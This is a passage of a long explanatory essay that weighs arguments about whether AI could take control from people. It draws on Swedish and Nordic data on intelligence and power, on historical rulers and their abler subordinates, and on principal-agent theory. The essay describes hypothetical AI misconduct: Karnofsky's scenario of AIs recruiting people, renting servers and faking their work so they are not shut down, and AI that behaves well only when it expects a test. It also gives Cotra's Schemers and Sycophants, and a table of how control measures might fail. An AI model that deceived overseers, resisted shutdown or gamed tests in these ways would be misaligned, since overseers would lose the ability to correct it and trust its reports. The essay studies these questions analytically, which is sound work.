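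Karnofsky says little about how AI systems would coordinate, noting only that they could email each other. To avoid being shut down, he says, they might recruit people with money, promises or threats, and have them rent servers that would legally belong to humans. They might also fake their work, so that a company believed its machines were making it money when they were doing something else. He compares the result to a revolution, in which people mostly don't attack the government until they see a chance to win together.

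Copies of one AI have an advantage over human rebels, because they would probably share the same goals and know this about each other. A company also has advantages over human rulers, because it can read its AI systems' messages, erase their memories and test how they would respond to an invitation to rebel. Karnofsky shows that people could lose this contest to machines no cleverer than themselves, though he does not show that they would. He also shows that the usual reassurance, that people could unplug the machines, holds only while people know which ones to unplug.

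### Succession as the normal course of events

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. He expects control to pass to AI without any need for a revolt. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he gave his reasons in four steps:

1. Humanity has no government or shared point of view that could decide how the world is run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
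3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent parties will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to AI-enhanced people. If some people could enhance themselves enough to keep up with AI, humans of a sort would still be in charge, but most people alive today might have no more power than they would under AI.

Recent progress makes step 2 easy to accept, and MIRI's argument about Go and computing power supports step 3. Step 1 is true, but it doesn't prove as much as Sutton's argument requires. Governments have restricted nuclear and biological weapons without agreeing on how to run the world. They might restrict AI too, although that would be harder because AI is far more profitable than those weapons.

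Step 4 seems to contradict what Patel and Grace observe about human geniuses, who seldom become powerful or very rich. One possible answer is that a small advantage adds up over many contests. Suppose two parties divide an economy into 100 equal stakes, and the winner of each contest takes one stake from the loser. The abler party starts with only 5 stakes but wins 55 percent of the contests. A standard formula from probability theory gives its chance of ending up with everything:

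$$P=\frac{1-(0.45/0.55)^{5}}{1-(0.45/0.55)^{100}}\approx 0.63$$

With no advantage, the chance would be 5 percent. If the more capable party started with 20 stakes, it would be 98 percent. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a forum essay, similarly argues from competitive video games that an AI only has to make slightly but consistently better decisions than the people opposing it.

The calculation assumes that the contests never stop and that winners keep what they win. Both assumptions often fail in human societies, which tax fortunes, divide estates among heirs, break up monopolies and vote leaders out. This may partly explain why clever families do not own everything. Sutton's step 4 is therefore most plausible where nobody can change the rules, such as in competition between states, or where the winners have already bought influence over the rules.

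Unlike Russell or Karnofsky, Sutton thinks succession could be good. He sees AI as humanity's offspring, and suggests that people can choose to be proud of it or horrified by it. He also thinks the world is in a bad enough state to make change less frightening. Parents can reasonably be happy to be outlived by children who surpass them. But children don't usually take their parents' home while the parents still live there, and parents have usually had years to pass on what they care about.

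Karnofsky considers a related argument, that AI systems may have rights and that it might be fine if they won. He would welcome a compromise that respected any rights they had. But if AI defeated people outright, he would expect it to run the world according to whatever goals it happened to have, which might give no weight to beauty or to preventing suffering. Sutton's optimism therefore depends on what the successors value, which he does not address in his four steps.

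### One success, with more than one explanation

All of these arguments except Karnofsky's rely to some extent on how humans came to dominate other species. Human control of dogs, cattle and elephants counts as a single success, not several independent tests, because the same species is in control each time.

It is also unclear which ability put humans in control. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and was a fairly rare forager for most of that time. People began farming only about 12,000 years ago, and nothing suggests that they had just become more intelligent. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their position mainly to cumulative culture, meaning skills and knowledge that each generation learns from others and adds to. He describes European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for generations.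 The explorers were intelligent, but they could not work out in a few months what the locals had learned over centuries.

A 2007 experiment also supports this. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, and much better on tests of social skills such as learning from a demonstration. Adults would have beaten the chimpanzees on every test, but they would also have had many years of learning from other people.

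If Henrich is right, humans' advantage comes from many minds that learn from each other, and the gorilla problem is misleading about a single AI somewhat cleverer than any person. Such an AI would resemble Grace's Stone Age genius more than humanity. Individual minds still matter on his account, since gorillas have had as long as humans to build a culture and have accumulated very little.

AI may be unusually good at accumulating and sharing knowledge. MIRI's example of a data centre full of Einsteins was meant to show this, although human writing leaves out much of the practical knowledge of surgeons and engineers. In a 2023 Spectator interview, *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, Hinton compared digital agents that share what they learn to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients. Human apprentices take years to learn a trade, and much of what their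 teachers know is lost when the teachers die.

Developers do not usually let all copies of a model learn from one another's work in real time today, and they could decide never to allow it. But they would be giving up a much better product, a model that learns from millions of jobs at once.

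## How much intelligence helps a person gain power

Sutton predicts that the most intelligent parties will gain power over time, while Patel and Grace observe that brilliant people seldom have much of it. Both ideas can be tested on people, and the best data come from Sweden. For decades, Sweden required nearly all young men to take an intelligence test when they enlisted for military service, usually at 18. Better scores led to better military placements, so the men had a reason to try hard. Researchers have since matched the scores with election lists, tax records and company registers. The men took the test long before most of them held any important job, so power cannot have raised their scores.

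Results below are in standard deviations, the usual unit for how far a score lies from the average. One standard deviation is 15 IQ points. About 16 percent of people score more than one standard deviation above the average, and about 2 percent score more than two.

### Politicians and chief executives

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) studied all of the more than 200,000 people who ran for Sweden's parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won a seat. Intelligence test scores were available for men born between 1951 and 1980. The average score rose with rank, from unsuccessful candidates to councillors to mayors to members of parliament (MPs). Mayors averaged 0.68 standard deviations above the male average and MPs 0.84, or IQs of about 110 and 113. Roughly a fifth of Swedish men score higher than the average MP.

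Family background explains only part of this. The elected men also outscored their own brothers, by 70 percent as much as they outscored the whole population. So a man's own ability seems to affect either whether a party picks him as a candidate or whether he decides to run.

But ability does not fully determine who gets the most power. Swedes commonly consider a mayor more influential than an ordinary MP, yet the mayors scored lower. Doctors, academic economists and political scientists all outscored the MPs. Politicians did better on a second score, which psychologists gave each man after an interview to assess qualities such as emotional stability and social maturity. The academics had some of the lowest scores here. LeCun's remark that politicians often have staff smarter than they are is therefore plausible for Sweden, though a typical Swedish MP is more intelligent than most of his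 voters.

Grace describes the scores of elected representatives as only a "slightly shifted curve". That fits the unsuccessful candidates but understates how far MPs' scores are shifted. If MPs' scores vary as much as other men's, a shift of 0.84 standard deviations would put about 18 percent of them in the test's top category, which only 4 percent of men reach.

These figures cover men in one country, where parties rank the candidates and voters rarely change the order. Women did not take the test, so Dal Bó and colleagues could only compare their earnings with those of similar women. By that measure, female politicians stood out at least as much as male ones. Systems where candidates must raise their own campaign money might reward different abilities.

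*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same military test to study business leaders. It covered 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets above $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83 percent of men. Fewer than one in five of these large-company chiefs were in the top 5 percent. The psychologists' interview again separated the leaders more clearly, with the median large-company chief having done better on it than 92 percent of men.

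The military also measured the men's height, so its data can test Patel's guess that extreme power may correlate with intelligence even less than with height. The median chief executive of a large company was taller than 74 percent of men. In Adams and colleagues' best prediction of which men would become chief executives, the interview score had 58 percent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. Patel's guess is therefore wrong for Swedish executives, though a centimetre of height still added almost as much to the prediction as an IQ point.

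The three traits together leave most of the outcome unexplained. For every man who ran a large company, more than a hundred other managers had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief but did not get such a job in those seven years. The traits also accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company chiefs received.

One possible reason, which Knüpfer and his colleagues suggested to Science Norway, is that many of the most intelligent people don't want the job, because the money may not seem worth the pressure and uncertainty. If they are right, the data understate how much intelligence helps people who want power, because they include clever people who never tried to get it. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the hundred other managers had at least chosen careers in management.

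### Earnings at the very top

Income is an imperfect measure of power, but researchers have data on far more high earners than heads of government. Grace cites an estimate that, in the general population, someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. The range matches a 2007 study by the economist Jay Zagorsky, who used a survey of about 7,400 Americans, mostly in their forties. He found that each IQ point went with $202 to $616 more income a year, or $6,060 to $18,480 for thirty points.

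Grace's figure is therefore accurate, but the incomes are from 2004, so the dollar amounts are now too low. *Monetary Valuation of Children’s Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, a review of such estimates, also notes that the link is reportedly stronger among women and disadvantaged minorities. An average also may not describe the few people who earn the most.

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) matched the military test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men with their wages around the age of 40. Cognitive ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the average. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

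The University of Amsterdam (2023) suggested in a press release that the explanation is luck and the social environment a person is born into. Luck could even produce the small drop in intelligence among the highest earners. Medicine, for example, pays able people well but rarely makes them extremely rich, while a risky business ruins most people who try it and makes a few very rich. The highest incomes would then go mainly to lucky people in risky careers, who need not be as clever as doctors.

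Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, did the same analysis for Finnish conscripts, with 336,000 men in his strictest sample, but found no levelling off. The differences in ability between neighbouring groups of earners grew towards the top. Men in the top 1 percent of earners were on average at the 80th percentile of ability, and 29 percent of them had the highest of the test's nine marks. Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg then studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports nearly the same pattern in both countries. Some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any of the top earners had very low scores.

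Nobody has fully explained why Sweden differs. Terviö considered whether future top earners in Sweden made less effort on the test, and whether the two countries distinguish earnings from investment income differently. The second idea has some support. In *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) found that ability predicts Swedes' capital income almost three times as well as their labour earnings. A study of wages alone therefore leaves out the income most closely linked to ability. Wash Park Prophet also notes in *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige...* (2023) that the top 1 percent of the Swedish sample was only about 590 men.

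The Finnish and Norwegian samples are much larger and agree with each other, so the levelling off is probably specific to Swedish wages. The disagreement has a limited effect on the historical claim, because in all three countries the top 1 percent are about one standard deviation above the middle, and a large minority of men are cleverer than a typical member of that group.

### How intelligent should a leader be?

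On a smaller scale, psychologists have studied who comes to lead a group and how well others think that person leads. In *Intelligence and leadership*, Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) combined 151 samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means one rises in exact step with the other. The correlation rose to 0.27 after they corrected for leaders varying less in intelligence than people in general. They concluded that the link was considerably weaker than researchers had believed.

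Nearly 95 percent of the studies measured intelligence with paper-and-pencil tests, according to the University of Florida's *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004). The others asked people how clever the leader seemed, and found a stronger link with leadership. Seeming clever may help a leader more than being clever, but people may also assume that a successful leader must be clever. Intelligence made more difference when leaders were under little stress and gave direct instructions, which makes sense because stress can keep a leader from planning well, and a good plan doesn't help if the leader doesn't tell anyone about it.

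The correlation of 0.21 may overstate the effect of intelligence itself. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) objected that such studies had looked at one kind of trait at a time. Personality traits had correlations of similar size, between 0.16 and 0.24, and nobody had checked how much of the link with intelligence would remain after accounting for personality.

Some leaders may also be too intelligent for the people they lead. The psychologist Dean Simonton proposed in 1985 that followers stop understanding a leader who is far more intelligent than they are. In his theory, the ideal leader is about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, above the group's average. In 2017 he and two colleagues tested this on 379 middle managers in 30 countries, each rated by about eight co-workers. Leadership ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

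Those were ratings of how managers behaved, and co-workers may underrate a manager whose decisions are good but hard to follow. Simonton's ideal also depends on the group, so a leader with an IQ of 140 might do badly in a sales office and well in a physics laboratory. If the problem is mainly that people don't understand the leader, a leader who learned to explain things simply could avoid much of it.

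### What a modest correlation implies

Suppose that power and cognitive ability correlate at 0.3 and that both follow a bell curve. Nobody has measured everyone's power on a single scale, but the Swedish data provide a rough check. The numbers in Adams and colleagues' paper imply that about one man in 9,000 ran a large company. If those were the most powerful men, their median test score would imply a correlation of about 0.24, so 0.3 is, if anything, slightly too high.

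Now take someone at a level of power that only one person in a million reaches, which is about 4.75 standard deviations above the average. That person's expected ability is

$$0.3\times 4.75\approx 1.4\ \text{standard deviations,}$$

or an IQ of about 121. About 8 percent of people are cleverer than that, which would be more than 20 million people in a country of 300 million. Reaching such a position also takes ambition, connections and luck, and someone who has a great deal of these needs less intelligence. Even if the correlation were 0.6, twice as high, about 650,000 people in that country would be cleverer than a typical person at this level.

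Even so, the very powerful are cleverer than most of their subjects. At a correlation of 0.3, about two-thirds of people at the one-in-a-million level of power would have IQs between 107 and 136. A random member of the public would be cleverer than a random member of this group only about 15 percent of the time.

If these assumptions hold, the historical claim is therefore wrong about rulers and ordinary subjects. It is more plausible for rulers and their expert advisers, since experts are also a select group. The Nordic data don't cover the many past rulers who inherited their position, but a king of average intelligence would still be more intelligent than half of his subjects. The less intelligent would rule in most cases only if societies chose rulers of below-average intelligence.

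Intelligence also affects a person's chances more than a correlation of 0.3 might suggest. On the same assumptions, someone with an IQ of 130 is about 20 times as likely as someone of average IQ to reach the one-in-a-million level. Someone with an IQ of 70, like the hypothetical president in the reply to Patel's essay, is about a thirtieth as likely as the average person. But even with an IQ of 130, the chance is only about seven in a million. So intelligence can be a real advantage in gaining power even though, as Grace says, nearly all brilliant people live much like everyone else.

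### Why the slope cannot be extended to AI

The same calculation gives no reason to expect that a superintelligence would be only about as powerful as the head of a major country, even though it produces that result. Suppose a system is 20 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence, which would be an IQ of 400. Multiplying by 0.3 gives an expected level of power six standard deviations above the average. One person in a billion reaches that level, or about eight people in the world, which is why the result is roughly the power of a major country's leader. It would be good news if a superintelligence had no more power than that.

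IQ only compares people with one another, so an IQ of 400 corresponds to no rank, and no existing test could measure it.

The correlation would also change if the differences in ability were larger. In the example, 0.3 is low because people differ so much in everything else that affects power. Suppose each standard deviation of ability keeps adding the same amount of power and everything else varies as it does now. If ability then varied $s$ times as much as it does among people, the correlation would be

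$$r=\frac{0.3\,s}{\sqrt{(0.3\,s)^2+0.91}}$$

where 0.91 is the variation due to everything else. When $s$ is 1, as it is among people, $r$ is 0.3. When $s$ is 10, $r$ is about 0.95, and ability decides nearly everything. This puts numbers on the comparison with boxers of different weights.

But each extra standard deviation of intelligence may not keep adding the same amount of power. Even among people, the pattern depends on the activity. Swedish wages suggest that the benefit levels off, Finnish and Norwegian earnings suggest that it grows, and Simonton's managers got worse ratings above a certain level of intelligence. There is no sign of a ceiling in science. Hsu's *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) describes a study of children who scored in the top 1 percent at age 13. Those in the top one in 10,000 later did much better than those who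 had only just qualified, on measures such as doctorates, patents and academic posts.

Above the human range, the benefit of more intelligence might jump if a system could do something no person can, such as design a weapon nobody else could counter. The benefit might also shrink in work that depends on predicting other people, for the reasons Barak and Edelman give. Human data cannot show which effect would be larger.

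The data also come from contests between people, since Swedish parties and company boards choose among human candidates. The 0.3 figure is too high for AI in one way, because an AI cannot run for mayor, and too low in another, because an AI can make a thousand copies of itself and a human candidate cannot.

### Grace's reply from chess

Grace anticipates the objection that people are too similar for the effects of intelligence to show. She replies that the best people are often far better than mediocre ones, even compared with the gap between the mediocre and the bottom. In chess, for example, she puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 Elo points, and the gap between amateur play and random moves at 400 to 2,800.

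Elo ratings predict results. If a player's rating is $d$ points below the opponent's, the share of the points she can expect to win is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{\,d/400}}$$

with a draw counting as half a point. A player who is 400 points weaker can expect one point from every 11 games, and a player who is 2,000 points weaker can expect one point from about 100,000.

The figure of 2,000 is about right for players with an international rating, since Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2,882 and the lowest rating the international federation gave until 2024 was 1,000. The other figure, as Grace says, comes from guesses on a question-and-answer website. It is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion, because the human range could be anywhere from five times as large as the gap below it to smaller than that gap.

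Grace also cites the history of chess programs, which reached amateur level in the 1950s but world champion level only in 1997. If people were nearly identical at chess, the programs should have passed all of them within a few years. But Go programs passed the whole range of professional players in about a year, so the time programs take to pass human players depends on the game, how much of the human range is being considered, and how fast research is moving.

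The more serious weakness is that a 2,000-point gap in chess ratings does not show a vast gap in general intelligence. A champion has spent many thousands of hours studying chess, and a beginner who did the same would gain hundreds of points without becoming much more intelligent.

Grace is right that a person can be far better than others at one kind of reasoning and still have little power. Garry Kasparov was world chess champion for 15 years, then went into politics to oppose Putin, and has lived outside Russia since 2013. But his advantage was in chess, and Putin had the security services and state television. People who are very good at building alliances or winning votes do often become powerful. Nobody has ever been as far ahead of everyone else in persuasion, organisation and military planning as Kasparov was ahead of a beginner at chess, so history has no example of what such a person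 could do.

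## How rulers have controlled abler subordinates, and when they lost control

Rulers have often depended on subordinates who were better than they were at essential state work, such as keeping accounts, designing weapons or fighting. Some served for generations, while others killed the ruler and took his place. Because the best-known cases are not a random sample, they can show how control worked and why it failed, but not how often it failed.

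### Clerks, scholars and engineers

Wealthy Romans left much of their skilled work, including accounting, medicine and teaching, to educated slaves. The emperor Claudius, who ruled from AD 41 to 54, ran much of his government through former slaves. Narcissus handled his letters and Pallas his finances, and they knew the paperwork far better than he did. The Roman historian Tacitus describes how Narcissus used this position in AD 48, after the emperor's wife, Messalina, went through a wedding with another man. Claudius said over dinner that he would hear her defence the next day, but Narcissus had her killed that night.

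But neither freedman could have become emperor. The law barred them from high office, and when Narcissus addressed the legions, the soldiers jeered at him. Both men depended on a single patron, Claudius. Narcissus died within weeks of Claudius's death, and the next emperor, Nero, soon dismissed Pallas.

Ordinary slaves could hope for freedom and had much to fear. After a slave murdered the city prefect in AD 61, the authorities executed all 400 slaves in his household, which gave every slave in Rome a reason to report a plot.

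The Mongols who conquered northern China in the thirteenth century were much better at war than at collecting taxes. Yelü Chucai, a scholar who had served the previous dynasty, persuaded the khan Ögedei that taxing Chinese farmers would bring in more than turning their fields into pasture, and he was right. To keep such men from governing alone, the Mongols put Mongol overseers beside Chinese officials and brought in administrators from Central Asia. Yelü lost most of his influence when a Central Asian merchant offered to double the revenue.

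The Manchus, who took Beijing in 1644, numbered perhaps a million and ruled more than a hundred million people. They relied on Chinese scholars who had spent years preparing for the civil service examinations. Each of the six ministries had a Manchu head and a Chinese head. Officials could not serve in their home provinces, and some sent the emperor reports that their colleagues never saw.

Even so, the emperor did not always get his way. In *Soulstealers* (1990), the historian Philip Kuhn describes how the Qianlong Emperor ordered a hunt in 1768 for sorcerers who supposedly stole people's souls by cutting off their braids. Several governors stalled. Others sent him suspects who had confessed under torture, but officials in Beijing checked the confessions and found them unreliable. The emperor could dismiss any governor, but he eventually had to call off the hunt.

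Generals were more dangerous to the Manchus than scholars were. Wu Sangui, a Chinese general who had helped them conquer China, rebelled in 1673 even though his son was living at court as a hostage. The Manchus executed the son and took eight years to put down the revolt. In 1912 another general, Yuan Shikai, who controlled the country's most modern army, negotiated the last emperor's abdication and became president.

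Stalin used cruder methods on some of the best engineers in the world. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev led a group of 150 imprisoned specialists who worked under constant threat of reprisal, according to HistoryNet. Stalin sent them specifications through Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. The specialists had enough to eat, unlike prisoners in the labour camps, and good work could earn them freedom. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, came from the camps to work under Tupolev and won his release in 1944, HistoryNet reports. *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (David-Fox, 2016) summarises research by the historian Asif Siddiqi, who found that the police even arrested geologists and other specialists because they needed their skills.

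Prisoners designed the Pe-2 and Tu-2 bombers, which served in the Second World War. Stalin could not have designed either plane, but anyone could see whether it flew. He would have found it much harder to force good work out of people whose results he could not check.

### Who decided about the bomb

The Manhattan Project is a better test of who decides when experts and rulers disagree, because its scientists were free and most of them wanted to build the bomb. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, urged the US government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island before using it on Japan. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race.

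The government's advisers had already recommended an attack without warning when they asked four senior physicists for their opinion, including Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory. The four saw no acceptable alternative to military use, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. The officials did not have to overrule the scientists as a group, because the scientists disagreed with one another and the most senior ones sided with the government.

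In 1949 Oppenheimer and other advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman ordered one. In 1954, after a hearing at which the physicist Edward Teller testified against Oppenheimer, the commission voted four to one to withdraw his security clearance, a day before it would have expired, and the weapons programme continued without him. The official reasons for the commission's decision were his character and his associations with communists, but many historians think his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was part of the motive.

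The government therefore kept control of the decisions but not of the secrets. Despite armed guards and censored mail, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design, and the authorities did not find out for years.

### Soldiers and stewards who took over

Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, bought large numbers of Turkic boys from the steppe north of the Black Sea and trained them as cavalry. These slave soldiers, called Mamluks, fought better than the men he could recruit locally. He also expected them to be loyal, because they had no family or allies in Egypt.

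The Mamluks of the Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub were loyal to him. He died in 1249, during a war against French crusaders, and his Mamluks helped to win it. But his son Turanshah began giving their positions to his own followers, and in May 1250 the Mamluks killed him. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517. Their loyalty to a sultan did not pass to his heir. The historian David Ayalon emphasised that Mamluks were loyal to the master who had bought and freed them and to the comrades they had trained with.

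The Ottoman sultans raised their Janissaries in a similar way, by taking boys from Christian families, mostly in the Balkans. For about two centuries the Janissaries were among the best infantry in Europe. They became most dangerous when a sultan tried to replace them. In 1622 they killed the 17-year-old Osman II amid rumours that he was planning a new army. In 1807 they and their auxiliaries overthrew Selim III, who had built one. Mahmud II prepared for years before he moved against them in 1826. He won over the religious authorities and strengthened his artillery, which then shelled the Janissaries' barracks and killed thousands of them.

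The Janissaries never put one of their own men on the throne. Whenever they removed a sultan, they replaced him with another member of his family. The historian Baki Tezcan argues in *The Second Ottoman Empire* (2010) that their revolts helped to limit royal power, which may have suited many of the sultan's subjects.

The Merovingian kings of the Franks lost power more slowly. Their mayors of the palace began as managers of the royal household. They came to run the estates, hand out land and offices, and lead the army, so ambitious nobles learned to please the mayor instead of the king. In the 650s a mayor named Grimoald put his own son on the throne, but rivals captured and executed him. About a century later, the mayor Pippin the Short asked the pope whether a man without power should be called king, and the pope said no. Pippin took the crown in 751 and sent the last Merovingian king to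 a monastery.

Einhard, a courtier of Pippin's son Charlemagne, described the last Merovingian kings as long-haired figureheads who told ambassadors what others had instructed them to say. He was writing for the family that had replaced them, and modern historians think the kings kept real authority for longer than he admits.

Whether rulers kept control seems to have depended more on what their subordinates were good at than on how good they were. Tupolev and Oppenheimer were probably further ahead of their masters in skill than any Mamluk was, but their technical skill gave them no power to arrest anyone. The Mamluks and Janissaries already had the weapons, and the mayors of the palace already gave out the rewards. These cases suggest that people should worry less about letting AI do difficult science than about letting it run armies, police forces and payrolls. An AI scientist might still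 invent a weapon and use it without anyone's help, which Tupolev could not have done from prison.

### What would work on an AI

| Mechanism | Where it helped rulers | Where it failed | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Soviet guards | Mamluks and Janissaries were the ruler's force | People can switch off the systems they can find |
| Pay and rewards | Freedom for Roman slaves and Soviet engineers | The Merovingians let their mayors hand out the rewards | Developers reward good behaviour in training, but may reward the appearance of it |
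| Hostages | Roman households | Wu Sangui rebelled despite his son | An AI has no family, and may not care what happens to its copies |
| Rivalry among subordinates | Manchu and Chinese ministers; physicists who disagreed | Janissaries acted together | Different AI systems might check one another, but copies of one system are poor rivals |
| Replaceability | Examination candidates in China | Osman II had no other army ready | Easy while people or older systems can still do the work |
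| Legitimacy | Roman freedmen could not become emperor | Pippin obtained the pope's approval | An AI cannot hold office, but could act through someone who does |
| Dependence on the ruler | Narcissus and Pallas | Mamluks no longer needed the dynasty | AI needs chips and electricity, which people still supply |

Retraining looks like the biggest advantage people have over past rulers, since no king could rewrite his minister's character. The sultans came closest by taking the Mamluks and Janissaries as boys and spending years teaching them to be loyal, yet both groups revolted. AI developers have better tools, since they can put the same system through thousands of tests and return to an earlier version if the training goes wrong. But they cannot yet read an AI's motives reliably, so they might train it to behave well only when it expects a test.

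Being able to copy an AI gives people less control over it than it seems to. If a company shuts down one copy for misconduct and starts another, the replacement is the same model, so if the fault lies in the model, every copy will have it.

Switching an AI off is a more complete sanction than any Stalin had over his engineers, because a company can stop the system, examine it and start it again, while Stalin lost the work of any engineer he had shot. But the company must be able to manage without the system while it is off. Mahmud II could destroy the Janissaries only because he had other troops, and Osman II died before he had raised any.

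### Weber on officials

Officials can defeat a ruler's wishes without rebelling, as the Qianlong Emperor's governors did. The word "bureaucracy" was coined to suggest a servant trying to become the master, according to *Max Weber*, an introduction to the German sociologist's ideas on bureaucracy. In *Bureaucracy*, published after he died in 1920, Weber compared the political master facing a trained official to a "dilettante facing the expert". He thought this was true whether the master was a king, an elected president, a parliament or a whole people with the right to dismiss officials.

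Weber argued that officials increase their advantage by keeping what they know secret, and that they prefer a poorly informed parliament. He gives the example of Frederick the Great of Prussia, an absolute monarch whose officials ignored his angry decrees to abolish serfdom.

Weber argued that experts do not rule merely because they are indispensable. If being indispensable gave people power, slaves would have held it wherever the economy depended on their work. An enemy who occupies a country with a well-organised civil service need only replace the people at the top, because the rest will carry on. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised that the ministers he had made dependent on him continued with their work.

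Rulers can also protect themselves by having experts check one another in councils, keeping other candidates waiting for every post, and recruiting people without property, who depend on their salaries. Weber thought that a constitutional king often had more influence over his officials than an absolute monarch did, because he learned things from public criticism that his officials would not tell him. Anyone supervising AI would similarly need sources of information that the AI did not control.

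Weber thought officials knew more than everyone except private businesses, which usually know more about their own field than the government does because their mistakes cost them money. A regulator dealing with an AI company may therefore be an amateur facing experts even before the AI is smarter than anyone.

Sager and Rosser explain in *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) that Weber described an "ideal type", a simplified model that real administrations only partly match. His claim that a bureaucracy works for whoever controls it fits AI uncomfortably well. Human officials sometimes refuse to serve a usurper, whereas an AI administration that obeyed anyone with the right password would keep people in charge but might serve the wrong ones.

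### Do abler agents take more?

Economists study a similar problem in employment and other contracts. An agent who knows things that the principal who hired him cannot see can often obtain more than the minimum he would have worked for, and the extra is called an agency rent. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson argues that these rents are usually modest, and that economists have not found that smarter agents get disproportionately larger ones. Most economic models of agency already assume agents who reason perfectly.

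Hanson was answering a scenario by Christiano in which AI systems become so good at meeting measurable targets that people gradually lose their influence over the future. Hanson expects that if abler agents produce twice as much value, they will take about twice as much for themselves, which still leaves the person they work for better off. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to manage the kingdom, and suspects the child would do better with more capable managers.

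A standard model shows where the rents come from. Suppose a king pays his steward a bonus $w$ when the estate's accounts look good, and nothing otherwise. Working hard costs the steward $c$. The accounts look good with probability $p$ if he works and $q$ if he doesn't. He will work only if $pw-c\ge qw$, so the smallest bonus that makes him work is $c/(p-q)$. His rent, meaning his expected pay minus the cost of working, is then

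$$R=\frac{pc}{p-q}-c=\frac{qc}{p-q}$$

With a cost of 100 coins, $p=0.8$ and $q=0.4$, the rent is 100 coins. A steward who farms better might raise $p$ to 0.9, which would lower his rent to 80 coins. But a steward who is better at making a neglected estate look healthy might raise $q$ to 0.6, which would increase his rent to 300 coins. An abler steward can therefore help or hurt the king, depending on whether he uses his ability to farm or to hide neglect. Hanson's optimism is reasonable for agents whose work is easy to check.

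The steward in this model can only work or shirk, so he cannot, for example, poison the king. In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) object that nearly all such models assume the principal knows everything the agent could do, whereas many people who worry about AI expect it to do something nobody thought of. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. The models' results also change greatly when their assumptions change slightly, and most of the models assume that a court will enforce the contract.

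Carlier and Davidson do not claim that AI would take enormous rents. Because AI is easy to copy, competition between systems might keep the rents low, and a system that people switch off after each task would struggle to save anything. Christiano told them he expected only ordinary rents. The danger in his scenario comes later, when AI systems have accumulated enough influence to use it against people. The models do not cover that stage, because economists would not count an employee using his saved wages to attack his employer as an agency rent.

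Hanson replied that critics can accuse any theory of resting on assumptions, and that people who think AI is radically different have to argue that it is. He is right that they have to make the argument, but the literature is weak evidence about less capable principals because only two of its thousands of papers study them.

Carlier and Davidson suggest looking instead at rulers whose own guards killed them. In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong gave real examples of Hanson's child monarch. Richard III was the official protector of the twelve-year-old Edward V of England and took his throne. The chief minister of the Thai kingdom of Ayutthaya deposed its ten-year-old king after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists study agents in places with strong institutions, where someone will punish the worst betrayals.

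A commenter objected that Armstrong had picked only the failures. It would be more useful to compare how often ministers deposed child rulers and adult rulers. Some child rulers did very well. The Kangxi Emperor, who later defeated Wu Sangui, came to the throne at six and had his most powerful regent arrested at 15. He could do this only because other able adults were willing to help him.

Researchers have since applied the theory to AI systems. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines it with the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) examines teams in which one AI assigns tasks to specialised ones. The supervising AI sees less of each task than the specialist does, so a specialist with goals of its own could mislead it. A person in charge of such a team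 would have to trust a supervisor that could be deceived.

### The child who inherits a company

Cotra uses an example much like Hanson's but reaches a more worrying conclusion. In a 2021 guest post on Karnofsky's blog, Cotra asks readers to imagine being eight years old and inheriting a $1 trillion company, with no trusted adult to help. The child has to hire someone to run the company, manage the money and act as a parent.

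Some applicants, whom Cotra calls Saints, sincerely want to help. Sycophants do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and Schemers want the company for themselves. The child could ask applicants to explain their plans, but would not know which plans were good. Choosing the applicant who decided most like a child would ruin the company. A trial period would not help, because a Schemer would behave perfectly until he had the job. By the time the child grew up and saw the mistake, the money might be gone.

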